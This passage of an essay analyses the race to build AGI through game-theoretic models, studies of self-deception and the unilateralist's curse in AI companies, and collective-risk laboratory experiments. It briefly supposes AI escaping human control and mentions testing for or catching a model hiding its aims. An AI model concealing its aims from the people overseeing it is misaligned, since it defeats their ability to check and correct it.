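David Tan, a finance researcher, reaches a bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026). He models two players competing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do all human mental work at superhuman speed. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower.

Deploying costs the leader *I*. With probability *π* the AI is safe, and the leader wins a prize worth *V*. With probability 1 − *π* it isn't, and each player suffers a loss of *D*. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the two can expect:

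*leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I*

*follower: −(1 − π)D*

The expected loss from ruin is the same whether a player leads or follows, because the catastrophe reaches the follower too, so it cancels out when the player compares the two options. Leading is better whenever the prize is worth more than *I/π*, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

Tan then works out when leading is worthwhile compared with nobody deploying. The catastrophe does count in this comparison, and the prize must be worth more than *(I + (1 − π)D)/π*.

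Suppose deploying costs 1 and the AI has an even chance of being safe.

| Cost of ruin to each player | Prize at which leading beats following | Prize at which leading beats nobody deploying |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 100 | 2 | 102 |

If the prize is worth 5 and a catastrophe means a loss of 10, the leader can expect to lose 3.5 and the follower 5. Each player would therefore rather lead than follow, although both would be better off if neither deployed. Tan calls the range of prizes between the two thresholds the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens this region but doesn't change the prize at which players start to prefer leading.

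He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that doesn't start a nuclear war can expect to survive, so the harm from war doesn't cancel out, and a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. His formula for when a nuclear first strike is worthwhile is the same as his formula for when leading is better than nobody deploying, and the two cases differ only in what happens to a player who holds back.

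Hunter Ash, a commentator quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that AGI differs from nuclear weapons. Countries can build nuclear weapons without using them, but he thinks that on the pessimists' own view, building AGI and "firing" it are the same act. If a country's enemy secretly built a safe AGI, the country would already have lost and would have no means of retaliating.

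Tan's remedies change the payoffs. He suggests that developers put up a large deposit, which they lose if they deploy a system without independent safety certification. Only the leader can lose the deposit, so it doesn't cancel out. For the leader to choose what is best for both players, the deposit would have to be twice the loss that ruin causes each of them, and Tan accepts that nobody could pay that for a global catastrophe. He also suggests guaranteeing the follower a share of the prize. When ruin causes a loss of 10, the suicide region disappears once the follower's share reaches about 45 per cent. That is close to an equal split, and it is hard to see who would enforce it if winning brought as much power as Tan supposes.

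### What each player expects of the other

Tan's suicide region is the middle range of Grace's mixed game, though neither of them makes the comparison. Suppose the prize is worth 10, ruin is a loss of 10 and deploying costs 1. In Tan's game, leading is then better than following when the chance of doom is below 90 per cent, but worse than nobody deploying when it is above 45 per cent. Grace's game has the same two thresholds, even though her loser hands over 10 and Tan's follower only misses out on 10. They match because, in both games, a player whose rival builds is 10 better off by building too if there is no catastrophe, less the cost of 1.

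In that range, Grace's game has two equilibria, one where both players build and one where both hold back. Holding back is an equilibrium because a player who builds alone does worse than if neither builds. The same is true of Tan's payoffs if each player chooses only once. His result comes from comparing leading with following, but a player can follow only if the other deploys first. Two players in the suicide region would therefore both wait if they trusted each other to do so.

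A wider suicide region can therefore be good news. When the loss from ruin rises from 10 to 100, prizes between 12 and 102 fall inside the region. A player offered a prize of 50 would previously have deployed even if the rival was certain to hold back, but would now deploy only for fear that the rival was about to. The larger loss turns a game in which deploying was always best into a coordination game.

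Real developers are rarely certain what their rivals will do, so the loss from ruin no longer cancels out when they compare deploying with waiting. Suppose the prize is worth 10, deploying costs 1, ruin means a loss of 100, and the AI has an even chance of being safe. A player who deploys can expect to lose 46, while one who waits can expect to lose 50 if the rival deploys and nothing otherwise. Waiting is therefore better if the rival is less than 92 per cent likely to deploy.

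| Cost of ruin to each player | Deploy only if the rival is at least this likely to deploy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 20% |
| 100 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 99.2% |

So a worse catastrophe does deter, and deters strongly, unless the players are almost sure of each other's recklessness.

A slightly earlier model gives more reason for hope than Tan's. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development. Accelerating makes a country more likely to get AGI first, but if either country accelerates, both face the extra danger.

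Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second is worth 20, and a country that accelerates alone has a 70 per cent chance of being first. At equal speeds, each country can expect a prize of 60. Accelerating alone raises that to 76. If the shared cost is less than 16, this is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If it is more than 16, a country that accelerates alone loses more than it gains, so two countries developing at the normal speed have no reason to change.

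If the rival is already accelerating, though, the other country bears the shared cost whether or not it joins in. Joining in raises its expected prize from 44 to 60, so it should do so however large the cost is. The cost cancels out of the decision, as it does in Tan's argument. The two models give the same result for a rival who is certain to race, but only Tan's assumes such a rival. Tan defends this assumption by saying that Abraham and colleagues describe the situation before a race begins, whereas he describes a race already under way, in which the opponent's acceleration is the default.

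That is a fair description of a rival who can't or won't stop, but not of every rival who is moving fast. A company may be racing today and still be willing to stop if its competitors did, and Tan's model gives it no way to find out whether they would.

A better argument supports his pessimism. Suppose the prize keeps growing, and both players can see that in two years deploying will be worthwhile even if the other does not. Each then expects the other to deploy in two years and plans to go slightly earlier. The other can foresee this and plan to go earlier still, so the date moves towards the present.

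But in Tan's own model safety improves with time, so deploying earlier means deploying a less safe AI. Suppose the prize is worth 10, ruin is a loss of 100, and a rival will deploy in a year with a 60 per cent chance that its AI is safe. A player who lets the rival win can expect to lose 40. A player who deploys today, with a 50 per cent chance of safety, can expect to lose 45. If a lead of one day were enough to win, the player would lose almost no safety by going first and would do better than by letting the rival win. When the players are neck and neck, the risk of ruin is about the same whoever goes first, so it doesn't affect the choice, but it does when going first means giving up months of safety work.

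Abraham and colleagues also look at a longer game, in which the countries earn ordinary returns from AI until AGI arrives. In this game, restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. With the same prizes and a shared cost of 10, the net temptation to accelerate alone is 6. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, restraint holds only if normal development earns about 0.7 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn 6 more. Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does, but the threat is a weak deterrent when the game may end next round.

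It also depends on each country being able to see what the other is doing, and Abraham and colleagues emphasize ways to verify this. But some kinds of information can make matters worse. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams racing to build the first AI and skimping on safety to win. They found that the danger grew as teams learned more about each other. More teams and more enmity between them could also raise the danger, especially when taking risks mattered more than skill.

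Tan suggests how both can be right. If monitoring shows that a rival is years from success or has kept a promise to stop, a developer can take the time to be careful. But if it shows that the rival is about to succeed, a developer who is behind may rush out whatever is ready.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which rivals sabotage each other's progress, although cooperating would bring more growth. Adding new weapons and the chance of a pre-emptive strike to the model makes the rivalry worse, but including risks to humanity's existence that build up over time can create conditions for cooperation.

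### Safer hands and warning shots

So far, both players' systems have been equally dangerous. Tan also considers a developer who believes that the rival's system is more likely to cause a catastrophe than their own. The cost of ruin no longer cancels, and it now favours racing. The advantage of leading over following becomes:

*π(self) × V − I + D × (π(self) − π(rival))*

He calls the last part the "saviour premium". Suppose Ines gives her own model a 60 per cent chance of being safe and her rival's a 50 per cent chance, and ruin would mean a loss of 100 to her. The premium is the 10-point difference multiplied by 100, which is 10. If deploying means a loss of 1, she should do it even if the model never earns her anything. If ruin would mean a loss of 1,000, the premium is 100, so the people most afraid of AI can have the strongest reason to race. She needn't be altruistic, since the loss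 she is trying to avoid may be her own death.

If Ines is right that she is the safer developer and that her rival will deploy if she doesn't, she makes everyone safer by deploying. But her rival may think the same way, and they can't both be the safer developer. Tan connects this with the unilateralist's curse, in which whoever is most optimistic about a risky step takes it and so decides for everyone. Believing that one is the safer developer is also a convenient justification for anyone who already wanted to build the AI.

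Hurrying can also erase the advantage. If Ines has to skip tests to finish first, and this lowers her model's chance of being safe from 60 to 50 per cent, the premium disappears. In TIME in 2023, Grace compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint, reasoning that Bob might sprint and would be less careful.

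Tan expects warning shots, harmful incidents that fall short of catastrophe but reveal a larger danger, to do little to slow the race. An incident may persuade developers that ruin would be worse than they thought, but the cost of ruin cancels out of their calculation. If they also think they are safer than their rivals, the incident raises the saviour premium and they speed up. He makes an exception for an incident bad enough to bring in new rules on liability or sharing the prize.

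But incidents also show how likely a catastrophe is, and that effect doesn't cancel out. If an incident lowers both players' estimate of the chance of safety from 50 to 10 per cent, the prize needed to make leading worthwhile rises from 2 to 10. That would make no difference if the prize were 1,000, so Tan could still be right about players who are certain that their rivals will deploy.

For everyone else, an incident can change what they expect of each other. Suppose the players in Grace's mixed game think the chance of doom is 40 per cent, and then both witness an accident that raises their estimate to 60 per cent. Before the accident, each would build whatever the other did. Afterwards, each should hold back unless the other is more likely than not to build, and each has reason to expect the other to hold back because each knows the other saw the same accident. OpenAI and Anthropic both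 paused some of their work after incidents in 2026, so an incident can slow a company at least for a while.

### Whether racing serves the racers

Tan sees the race between the United States and China as support for his model, because it sped up in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning about extinction. But the two countries would also have behaved this way if each was willing to stop but didn't trust the other to do so, or if they had misjudged the danger.

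Many people are building AI as fast as they can, but Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that this doesn't show going fast is in their interest. She imagines a group of champions playing aggressive chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, so their play wins them nothing. She also imagines several cities, each straining to drag a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies get theirs in. The horses may be full of treasure or enemy soldiers, so seeing the neighbours pull one in is a poor reason for a city to want its own.

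Grace thinks the distinction matters because people use the race to excuse both putting others at great risk and giving up on persuading rivals to slow down. Both excuses hold only if the incentives favour racing. Better information could stop racers who are mistaken about their incentives, but not those who are in a true prisoner's dilemma and already understand their position.

The Trojan horse analogy leaves out the best argument for racing. A city that kept its gates shut would be safe from the soldiers in its neighbour's horse, but an AI that escaped human control in one country could kill people in every country. If a country's rivals will build such an AI whatever it does, holding back would not protect anyone.

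Grace's 2022 essay presents this reply as her friends make it. They say that if a rival will build powerful AI anyway, and there is even a slight chance of surviving it, then racing is worthwhile so that the better side wins. Even if most outcomes are terrible, they argue, the whole future in the others depends on who is in control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a treaty would be very unstable because breaking it would be so tempting, and that falling months behind might mean being left behind permanently.

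This reply is hard to rebut if the rival is truly committed to building. In Grace's mixed game, building is the right response to a builder unless the chance of doom is above 90 per cent. She accepts that silently holding back and hoping may not make sense if you know the other side is racing. She suggests talking to them first, because both sides holding back is often an equilibrium too. The argument for racing therefore needs evidence that the rival would continue even if everyone else stopped. The rival's current building doesn't show this, because Ines is currently building too.

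Even when a rival is committed to racing, going faster isn't always the best choice. Grace describes a more detailed model where each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. In one example, AI made without safety work has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and a further 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival is putting everything into speed, and would be somewhat more likely than you to misuse a victory. Putting everything into safety reduces your chance of winning from 50 per cent to zero, but it is still your best choice because it gets the rival halfway to full safety, which is worth more than the chance of winning.

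This result depends on caring much more about how the future turns out than about who wins. In TIME, Grace notes that for most people it may hardly matter whether Meta beats Microsoft, but that investors and researchers chasing fame and fortune might care a lot. Suppose Ines faces only the 7 per cent risk of doom, and her working on safety would halve it. If she races, she has a 93 per cent chance of surviving and an even chance of the fortune that makes her life 10 per cent better. If she works on safety, she has a 96.5 per cent chance of surviving and no fortune. Racing is slightly better for her, although it means 280 million more expected deaths. If the fortune improved her life by only 5 per cent, working on safety and letting her rival win would be better for her.

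## How people come to discount a danger to themselves

Ines knew how dangerous her model was, so she could work out whether racing was in her interest. A real developer has to estimate the danger, usually after she has taken the job, hired the staff and promised investors a product. If her estimate is too low, she can reason correctly from it and still take a risk she would have refused if she had known its size.

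### Getting used to a dangerous job

The economists George Akerlof and William Dickens offered an early explanation in 1982. They drew on the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people can feel after making a choice and giving up the alternatives. As FEE, an American free-market foundation, summarises their argument, workers first take a hazardous job because it pays more, then ease their discomfort by convincing themselves that the job is safe. When they are offered safety equipment for sale, they turn it down because they no longer think they are in danger.

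Suppose Tom takes a job in a chemical plant. Each year he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an injury as bad for him as losing $1 million, so on average the danger is as bad as losing $1,000 a year. If he admits the danger, worrying about it is as bad as losing another $900 a year. He can do nothing about the danger in the first year, but in the second he can buy a $400 mask that removes both the danger and the worry.

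| | Cost in year 1 | Cost in year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom admits the danger and buys the mask | $1,900 | $400 | $2,300 |
| Tom thinks the job is safe and buys nothing | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Tom thinks the job is safe, but the law makes him buy the mask | $1,000 | $400 | $1,400 |

Tom's false belief spares him $900 of worry in the first year and costs him $600 in the second. If peace of mind counts as part of his private interest, he does well to deceive himself. He does even better if the law makes him buy the mask, which is roughly how Akerlof and Dickens argued for safety legislation.

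If avoiding the worry had been worth only $300 to Tom, admitting the danger would have been the better choice, at a total cost of $1,700. He might still have talked himself out of worrying in the first year without thinking about what he would do when masks became available, which would be a tracking failure. A developer could make the same mistake if she stopped worrying while nobody could test a model for hidden aims, and then saw no reason to pay for a good test when one appeared.

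Research on workers gives the theory only limited support. Econlib's *Job Safety* describes a survey of 496 workers in which 24 per cent of those in the safest industries considered their jobs dangerous, and the proportion was higher in industries with more injuries. So people in hazardous jobs hadn't generally persuaded themselves that they were safe. Viscusi and O'Connor (1984), in *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling*, cite similar results from Viscusi's earlier work, which also found that workers who saw a danger earned extra pay for it. They describe workers as learning a job's risks by doing it and leaving if it turns out badly.

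A logger can know that logging is dangerous and still think he will be fine, so these findings don't rule out some self-deception. Loggers also see colleagues get hurt, which makes the danger hard to deny for long. AI developers can learn from smaller accidents, but they can't learn from being killed by an AI.

### When denial spreads

Tom could have deceived himself without any help, but in a company, whether people face bad news can also depend on whether their colleagues do. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models a team whose members work on a joint project and all receive the same news about it. Each member either takes in bad news or ignores it, then decides whether to carry on. While they wait for the result, they feel hope or dread. Ignoring bad news makes the wait more pleasant, but it also leads people to put effort into a project they should drop.

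In one example, the members of a team begin 80 per cent confident that their project is sound. If everyone carries on, each member gains 10 if the project is sound and loses 10 if it isn't. A fifth of each member's result depends on their own decision and the rest on their colleagues' decisions. Carrying on also takes effort, which counts as a loss of 1. Members care about hope and dread a quarter as much as about the result itself.

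The team now gets bad news, which means the project is unsound. If Maya, a member of the team, ignores the news and carries on, she loses 1 in wasted effort and 2 in damage from her own decision, for a total of 3. The comfort she gets in return depends on her colleagues.

| Maya's colleagues | Result she expects if she faces the news | Result she expects if she ignores it | Value of the comfort |
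|---|---|---|---|
| Face the news | 0 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Ignore the news | −8 | 6 | 3.5 |

If her colleagues face the news, they will stop, so the truth is disappointing but harmless. The comfort of ignoring it is worth only 2.5, which doesn't make up for losing 3. If her colleagues ignore the news, facing it means knowing that they are about to cost her 8. The comfort of not knowing is then worth 3.5, so she ignores the news too. (She expects 6 instead of 10 in that case because a person who habitually ignores bad news can't fully trust her own good memories of a project, and falls back on her original 80 per cent.)

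When one person's denial leads them to carry on in a way that harms their colleagues, it makes denial more attractive to those colleagues. The same team can therefore settle into either realism or denial after the same news. If carrying on helps the colleagues, it makes denial less attractive to them. In Bénabou's example, a bank's staff keep issuing ordinary mortgages in a mild recession. The mortgages are still profitable for the bank, so each employee's optimism makes the recession less bad for the others, who then find it easier to face.

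For realism and denial both to be equilibria, the harm from other people's denial must also be large enough:

*(1 − q)(H − L) < (1 − a)(−L)*

Here *q* is the chance that the project is sound, *H* and *L* are its values when sound and unsound, and *a* is the share of each person's result that depends on their own decision. The left side measures how tempting it would be to think well of the project even if nobody else's denial did any harm. The right side is the harm that other people do by carrying on. For Maya's team, the left side is 4 and the right side is 8.

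Bénabou expects denial to spread most easily in projects that usually pay off but occasionally end in disaster, especially if people can't easily leave. An AI company fits this description well. Its employees may have most of their wealth in its shares, and resigning wouldn't protect them if its model could kill everyone.

Denial also tends to spread from the top. A worker can lose her job because her manager ignored bad news, but the manager loses little if the worker ignores it. Bénabou shows that the worker will then usually copy the manager's attitude, while the manager's attitude depends much less on hers. So if Ines refuses to hear about the danger, her staff have more reason to put it out of their minds.

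The same reasoning may apply when companies race each other. If a rival is determined to release a dangerous model, the truth is more frightening for Ines and she can do less about it, so denial can be more comforting. Denial also does her little harm, because everyone faces nearly the same danger whatever she does.

Self-deception makes it harder to tell whether someone takes a risk because of their incentives or because they fail to track the danger. One test is to raise what they stand to lose and see whether they stop. In Bénabou's model, people ignore less bad news when their own mistakes would harm them more, so people who were fooling themselves may also stop. A driver who stops jumping drawbridges once his children are in the car may have been fooling himself about the risk before, rather than weighing it correctly.

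### The most optimistic developer decides

Even if nobody is fooling themselves, the person who goes ahead may be the one who has underestimated the danger most. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines situations where any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone. Each person honestly estimates whether the step would do good. If it would do harm, a larger group is more likely to include someone who wrongly thinks it worthwhile and goes ahead. Tan drew on this idea when he discussed developers who each believe they are the safest.

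Five hypothetical developers are in Ines's position. Each can release a model whose true chance of killing everyone is 15 per cent. Like her, each will release it if they think the risk is below 9 per cent. They estimate the risk at 8, 13, 15, 17 and 22 per cent. Their average estimate is correct, and four of the five hold back, but the developer who estimated 8 per cent releases the model.

Suppose the developers' estimates are independent and follow a bell curve centred on the true risk, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Each developer then has an 11.5 per cent chance of estimating the risk at less than 9 per cent and so going ahead. If *p* is that chance and there are *N* developers, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

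| Number of developers | Average of the lowest estimate | Chance that someone releases the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0% | 12% |
| 2 | 12.2% | 22% |
| 5 | 9.2% | 46% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 71% |
| 20 | 5.7% | 91% |

In the table, the lowest estimate falls as the field grows because more people are making estimates, not because any developer becomes more reckless or less competent.

If Ines is about to release a model that four equally able people have decided to keep back, her estimate of the risk is probably the lowest of the five, and she should suspect that it is too low. Bostrom and colleagues show that people who want the best for everyone can correct for the curse without talking to each other, by demanding a larger margin of benefit before they act. They can also vote. If three of the five developers had to estimate the risk at below 9 per cent before anyone could release the model, the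 chance of a release would drop from 46 per cent to about 1 per cent.

The calculation overstates the problem if developers tend to make the same errors. They read the same papers, hire from the same universities and run similar tests. If all five always made the same estimate, they would be no more likely to release the model than a single developer would. But a vote wouldn't help much, because they would all make the same mistake.

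*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, objects that history doesn't support making people conform. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them, and many scientific advances came from people whose contemporaries disapproved. But Bostrom and colleagues suggest that we may remember the successes better than the failures. The historical record should be discounted further for AI that could kill everyone, because people lived to benefit from the past successes only because no past failure had killed everyone.

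### Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation

In the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares apply several psychological explanations to the people who run AI companies. They base some of their claims on public statements and label others as guesses.

Yudkowsky and Soares's first explanation is that people in AI have grown used to high risks. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. That is at least ten thousand times the bridge engineers' limit. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that someone who can quote such odds calmly must have grown used to them.

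Amodei could have other reasons for going ahead. A bridge engineer can usually reduce the risk by adding steel, whereas an AI developer may believe that a rival will build the technology anyway or that it will cure most diseases. By Bostrom's figures, a selfish person who expected to live for centuries might knowingly accept a risk of this size. Amodei's calm is harder to explain with these reasons, because people can be frightened by a risk even when they think it is worth taking.

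Yudkowsky and Soares also think developers are too optimistic about their plans. People often underestimate how long a project will take and how much will go wrong, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. They compare AI companies to a contractor who has never built a bridge, dismisses the engineers who write to him about the foundations, and puts the chance of trouble at 20 per cent "at worst". They say such a figure sounds like an attempt to avoid worrying people. The planning fallacy is well established, but whether it explains developers' estimates depends on how hard it is to make AI safe, which the two sides dispute.

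Third, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that some developers don't quite believe their own warnings. Someone may accept an argument that AI could end the world but not expect that outcome the way they expect traffic when crossing a road. Yudkowsky and Soares point to Sam Altman's remark, made before he helped found OpenAI, that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. They see no grief or horror in the remark and suspect that he wasn't really picturing his friends dead. They guess that people who talk this way want to sound visionary and unworried.

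This is the most speculative part of their account, and they say so. People joke about things that terrify them, and they can take precautions without feeling afraid. Still, a belief that someone never feels may have little effect on what they do. If Ines agreed that her model had a 20 per cent chance of killing her but had never imagined it happening, she might not look for a way to reduce that chance.

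Finally, they think that AI companies were likely to end up with leaders who could persuade themselves that building superintelligence would be all right. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, another page of the companion, says that before OpenAI was founded, they told Altman and Elon Musk that the idea seemed foolish and dangerous. It says that they also advised Amodei, before he joined the company, against scaling AI up. If so, these founders had at least heard the argument, though we can only infer what they thought afterwards.

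The people most worried about AI had less reason to start AI companies, so we would expect founders to be less worried than average even if nobody had deceived themselves. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that the selection happens years earlier, when people choose their careers. It can't be the whole explanation, because some founders give very high estimates of the danger and went ahead for another reason, such as believing they would be more careful than anyone else.

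Yudkowsky and Soares add that many employees now justify their work by saying that China would otherwise build the technology first, although OpenAI's founders didn't give this reason at the start. They guess that people like it because it sounds like a good enough justification. A justification that comes after the decision is suspicious, but it isn't always an excuse. Few people were worrying about a race with China in 2015, and a person's reasons for continuing can differ from their reasons for starting.

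### How companies weaken the fear of death

A company can also release a dangerous model even if no one in it has false hopes about AI. Each employee wants to live, but the company may not act as a single person who wants to live would.

People can come to discount a danger to themselves when they share responsibility for catching it. Imagine that a model has a fatal flaw, and that a reviewer who checks it properly has an 80 per cent chance of finding the flaw. If a company appoints one reviewer, who knows that nobody else will look, the flaw gets through 20 per cent of the time. If it appoints five, and each assumes that the others are being thorough, each may check properly only one time in five. The flaw then gets through about 42 per cent of the time, so the company is less safe with five reviewers than with one.

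Each of the five reviewers is making a mistake by their own standards, even though they may be entirely right about AI. They wrongly assume that the others are thorough. If the other four were, a fifth check would achieve almost nothing, and skipping it would be sensible. Because they aren't, one reviewer who always did the work would cut the chance of missing the flaw to about 10 per cent and be much less likely to die.

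Promotions can weaken caution even when everyone is well informed. Suppose Ines rewards her staff for launching on time. An engineer who delays a launch for three months might lose a promotion worth $100,000 but reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. At the ordinary value of a statistical life, that reduction is worth $13,200 to him, so he follows his private interest, says nothing, and the launch goes ahead. But if Ines values her own life at a hundred times as much, the delay would have been worth $1.32 million to her, and her promotion policy has given her staff a reason to put her in danger.

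Ines may never find out how dangerous her testers think a model is, because managers often soften bad news as they pass it up. The testers might think the model has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, a risk she would refuse to accept. If two layers of managers each halve the figure to avoid sounding alarmist, she hears 5 per cent and approves the release. Her belief is then false but perhaps reasonable, though it is partly her own doing if she has made it clear that she doesn't want to hear bad news.

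Bénabou cites two official inquiries that found failures of this general kind. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 blamed NASA's "strong cultural bias and its optimistic organizational thinking" for undermining its decisions. An audit of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, found that officials knew of numerous warning signs before the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in 2008 but did nothing to limit the risks. In both cases, the people who failed to act were mostly risking other people's lives or money. These examples are therefore better evidence that organisations can ignore warnings than that they would do so when everyone inside could die.

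Companies can guard against some of this by giving one person the job of stopping a launch, and by letting testers report directly to the top. Bénabou adds that they should protect dissenters before bad news arrives. Once people have committed to a project, someone who reminds them of its dangers mainly spoils their mood, and they may prefer to silence that person. He calls this the curse of Cassandra, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed.

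### Honest disagreement or motivated belief

These explanations all assume that developers underestimate the danger, which may not be true. Someone who has studied the arguments and sincerely concludes that the risk is one in a million isn't failing to act on a danger. Given what she knows, she is right to go ahead, even if she later turns out to be wrong. The decision of a sceptic such as LeCun to build AI therefore needs no psychological explanation.

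This objection is strong because nobody knows the true risk. Nobody can check estimates of extinction against a record of past extinctions, and informed people disagree enormously. If the risk is tiny, the pessimists' beliefs are the ones that need explaining, and the same theories could explain them. People who have spent years warning about AI have reputations and donations that depend on the danger, and friends who share their fears. Someone who thought the danger was small would probably not have chosen a career in preventing it.

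A developer can profit from optimism about AI without the profit having caused the optimism. The profit is even weaker evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares make that point against people who dismiss executives' warnings as hype, and it applies equally to people who dismiss executives' reassurances as greed.

Experiments can separate the two explanations by giving people a financial stake and seeing whether their beliefs change. Bénabou cites one in which Guy Mayraz assigned people to be buyers or sellers at a future price, then paid them to predict that price accurately. Their predictions varied with what they stood to gain. Because Mayraz assigned the roles, optimists choosing to be sellers can't explain the difference.

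Researchers can study how people's estimates of the danger change when their financial stakes do, though they can't randomly assign people to run AI companies. If an employee's estimate falls when her shares triple in value, and she has learned nothing new about AI, her belief is probably motivated. If it falls after she joins the company, the evidence is weaker, because she also gets to see its safety work. A better test would compare colleagues who have the same access to information but whose shares differ in value only because one happened to join before a boom.

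Another test is whether people react differently to good and bad news. An honest sceptic may change her mind slowly, but she should be about as slow with reassuring evidence as with alarming evidence of the same strength. In an experiment by David Eil and Justin Rao, also cited by Bénabou, people learned how they ranked in intelligence or looks. They took good news roughly at face value but gave bad news too little weight. The bias disappeared when the researchers assigned ranks at random, so that the ranks reflected nothing about the person.

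Some people in the experiment paid to avoid learning their exact score, much as many people avoid medical tests for fear of the result. A developer who turns down a cheap and informative safety test may be doing the same. Or she may think the test is worthless or the danger too small to justify it. To tell which, we would want to know whether she readily pays for equally doubtful tests that are likely to make her model look safe.

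Asking developers in advance what would change their minds would help. Suppose Ines, a developer, says in January that catching a model hiding its aims would double her estimate of the risk. If her team catches one in June, we can check whether she doubles it. She may have a good reason not to, such as a flaw in the test. But if she accepts every reassuring result and finds a flaw in every alarming one, honest disagreement becomes a much less likely explanation for her view of the risk.

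## Laboratory experiments on shared and rare losses

When an AI developer goes ahead with a risky system, outsiders can't easily tell whether she has misjudged the danger, because nobody knows how large it is. In a laboratory experiment, researchers set the odds and payments, so they can work out which choice serves each player's private interest and see whether the player makes it.

### Paying to prevent a shared loss

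*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which groups of six people could prevent a loss only by working together. Each player began with €40 and, in each of ten rounds, paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. Nobody got their payments back. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing it all, depending on the group.

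A fair share of the target was €20. Suppose five players pay theirs and the sixth, Leo, is deciding whether to pay his.

| Risk of losing everything | Leo keeps if he pays €20 | Leo expects if he pays nothing | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk of loss was 10 per cent, the players were right not to pay, since even the group as a whole did better by taking the risk. At 50 per cent, paying and not paying were equally good on average, so someone who disliked gambling should have paid. At 90 per cent, paying left a player five times as well off on average, so the five groups that failed did much worse by their own standard than they could have.

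Leo might still have had a good reason to refuse if he expected the fund to fall short anyway, because his €20 would then be wasted. This made it a coordination game. Six sensible people can miss the target even when they are close to it. Suppose a group is €4 short before the last round and each player has about €20 left. A player who pays the €4 keeps €16, and if everyone refuses, each can expect only €2. But a player who refuses keeps the full €20 if somebody else pays, so refusing is the better gamble for anyone who thinks it at least 78 per cent likely that somebody will. If each player can pay only €4 or nothing, and all six reason this way, each pays about a quarter of the time and the group misses the target about one time in six.

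Later groups facing a 90 per cent risk of loss did better than those of 2008. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues (2018) repeated the game with visitors to a fair in Barcelona, aged 11 to 73. All 24 groups reached the target. They paid more than their fair share early on, whereas the 2008 groups fell behind and the successful ones caught up only in the last rounds. Another 26 groups, whose members started with different sums, from €20 to €60, also all succeeded. The richest players, who had the most to lose, paid about €28 each and the poorest about €14, though the poorest gave up a larger share of what they had.

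In *Cooperative climate action under background risk*, Luo, de Boer and colleagues (2025) ran the game in Bonn, mostly with students. Players in a group that failed were certain to lose 90 per cent of their remaining money, and 15 of 17 groups succeeded. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) used the same certain loss at an Australian university but let players announce how much they planned to pay. Nine of their ten groups succeeded.

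Across the four experiments, 53 of 61 groups avoided the loss. Some players may have paid to help the climate, since Vicens and colleagues promised to plant trees with the money and Luo and colleagues bought emission permits. Even so, the 2008 result seems to understate how often groups succeed. Most groups can prevent a shared loss if they know the odds and the target and can see one another's payments.

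Luo and colleagues also gave some groups a separate 20 per cent chance of losing everything, whatever they paid. Again, 15 of 17 groups succeeded. This is a mild test of Growiec and Prettner's argument that people who expect to be ruined anyway will invest less in preventing disaster. The extra risk reduced the value of both choices by only a fifth, so paying a fair share was still worth five times as much as refusing.

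People do respond to how much danger they are in. *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* (Vriens, Szekely and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2018 experiment in which 286 people in Spain played a one-round version of the game every day for 28 days, in new groups each time. The risk of losing everything was 90 per cent for two weeks and 60 per cent for the other two. At both levels, a fair share was worth paying if the others paid theirs, but people cooperated more at 90 per cent. Cooperation rose at once when the risk increased halfway through, but declined only slowly when the risk decreased, because the higher risk had led people to form stronger expectations about what each member ought to pay.

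### Not knowing where the danger begins

Unlike the players in these games, who knew exactly how much would keep them safe, AI developers don't know how capable a system must be before people lose control of it. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the effect of this kind of uncertainty in an experiment that Hurlstone and colleagues describe.
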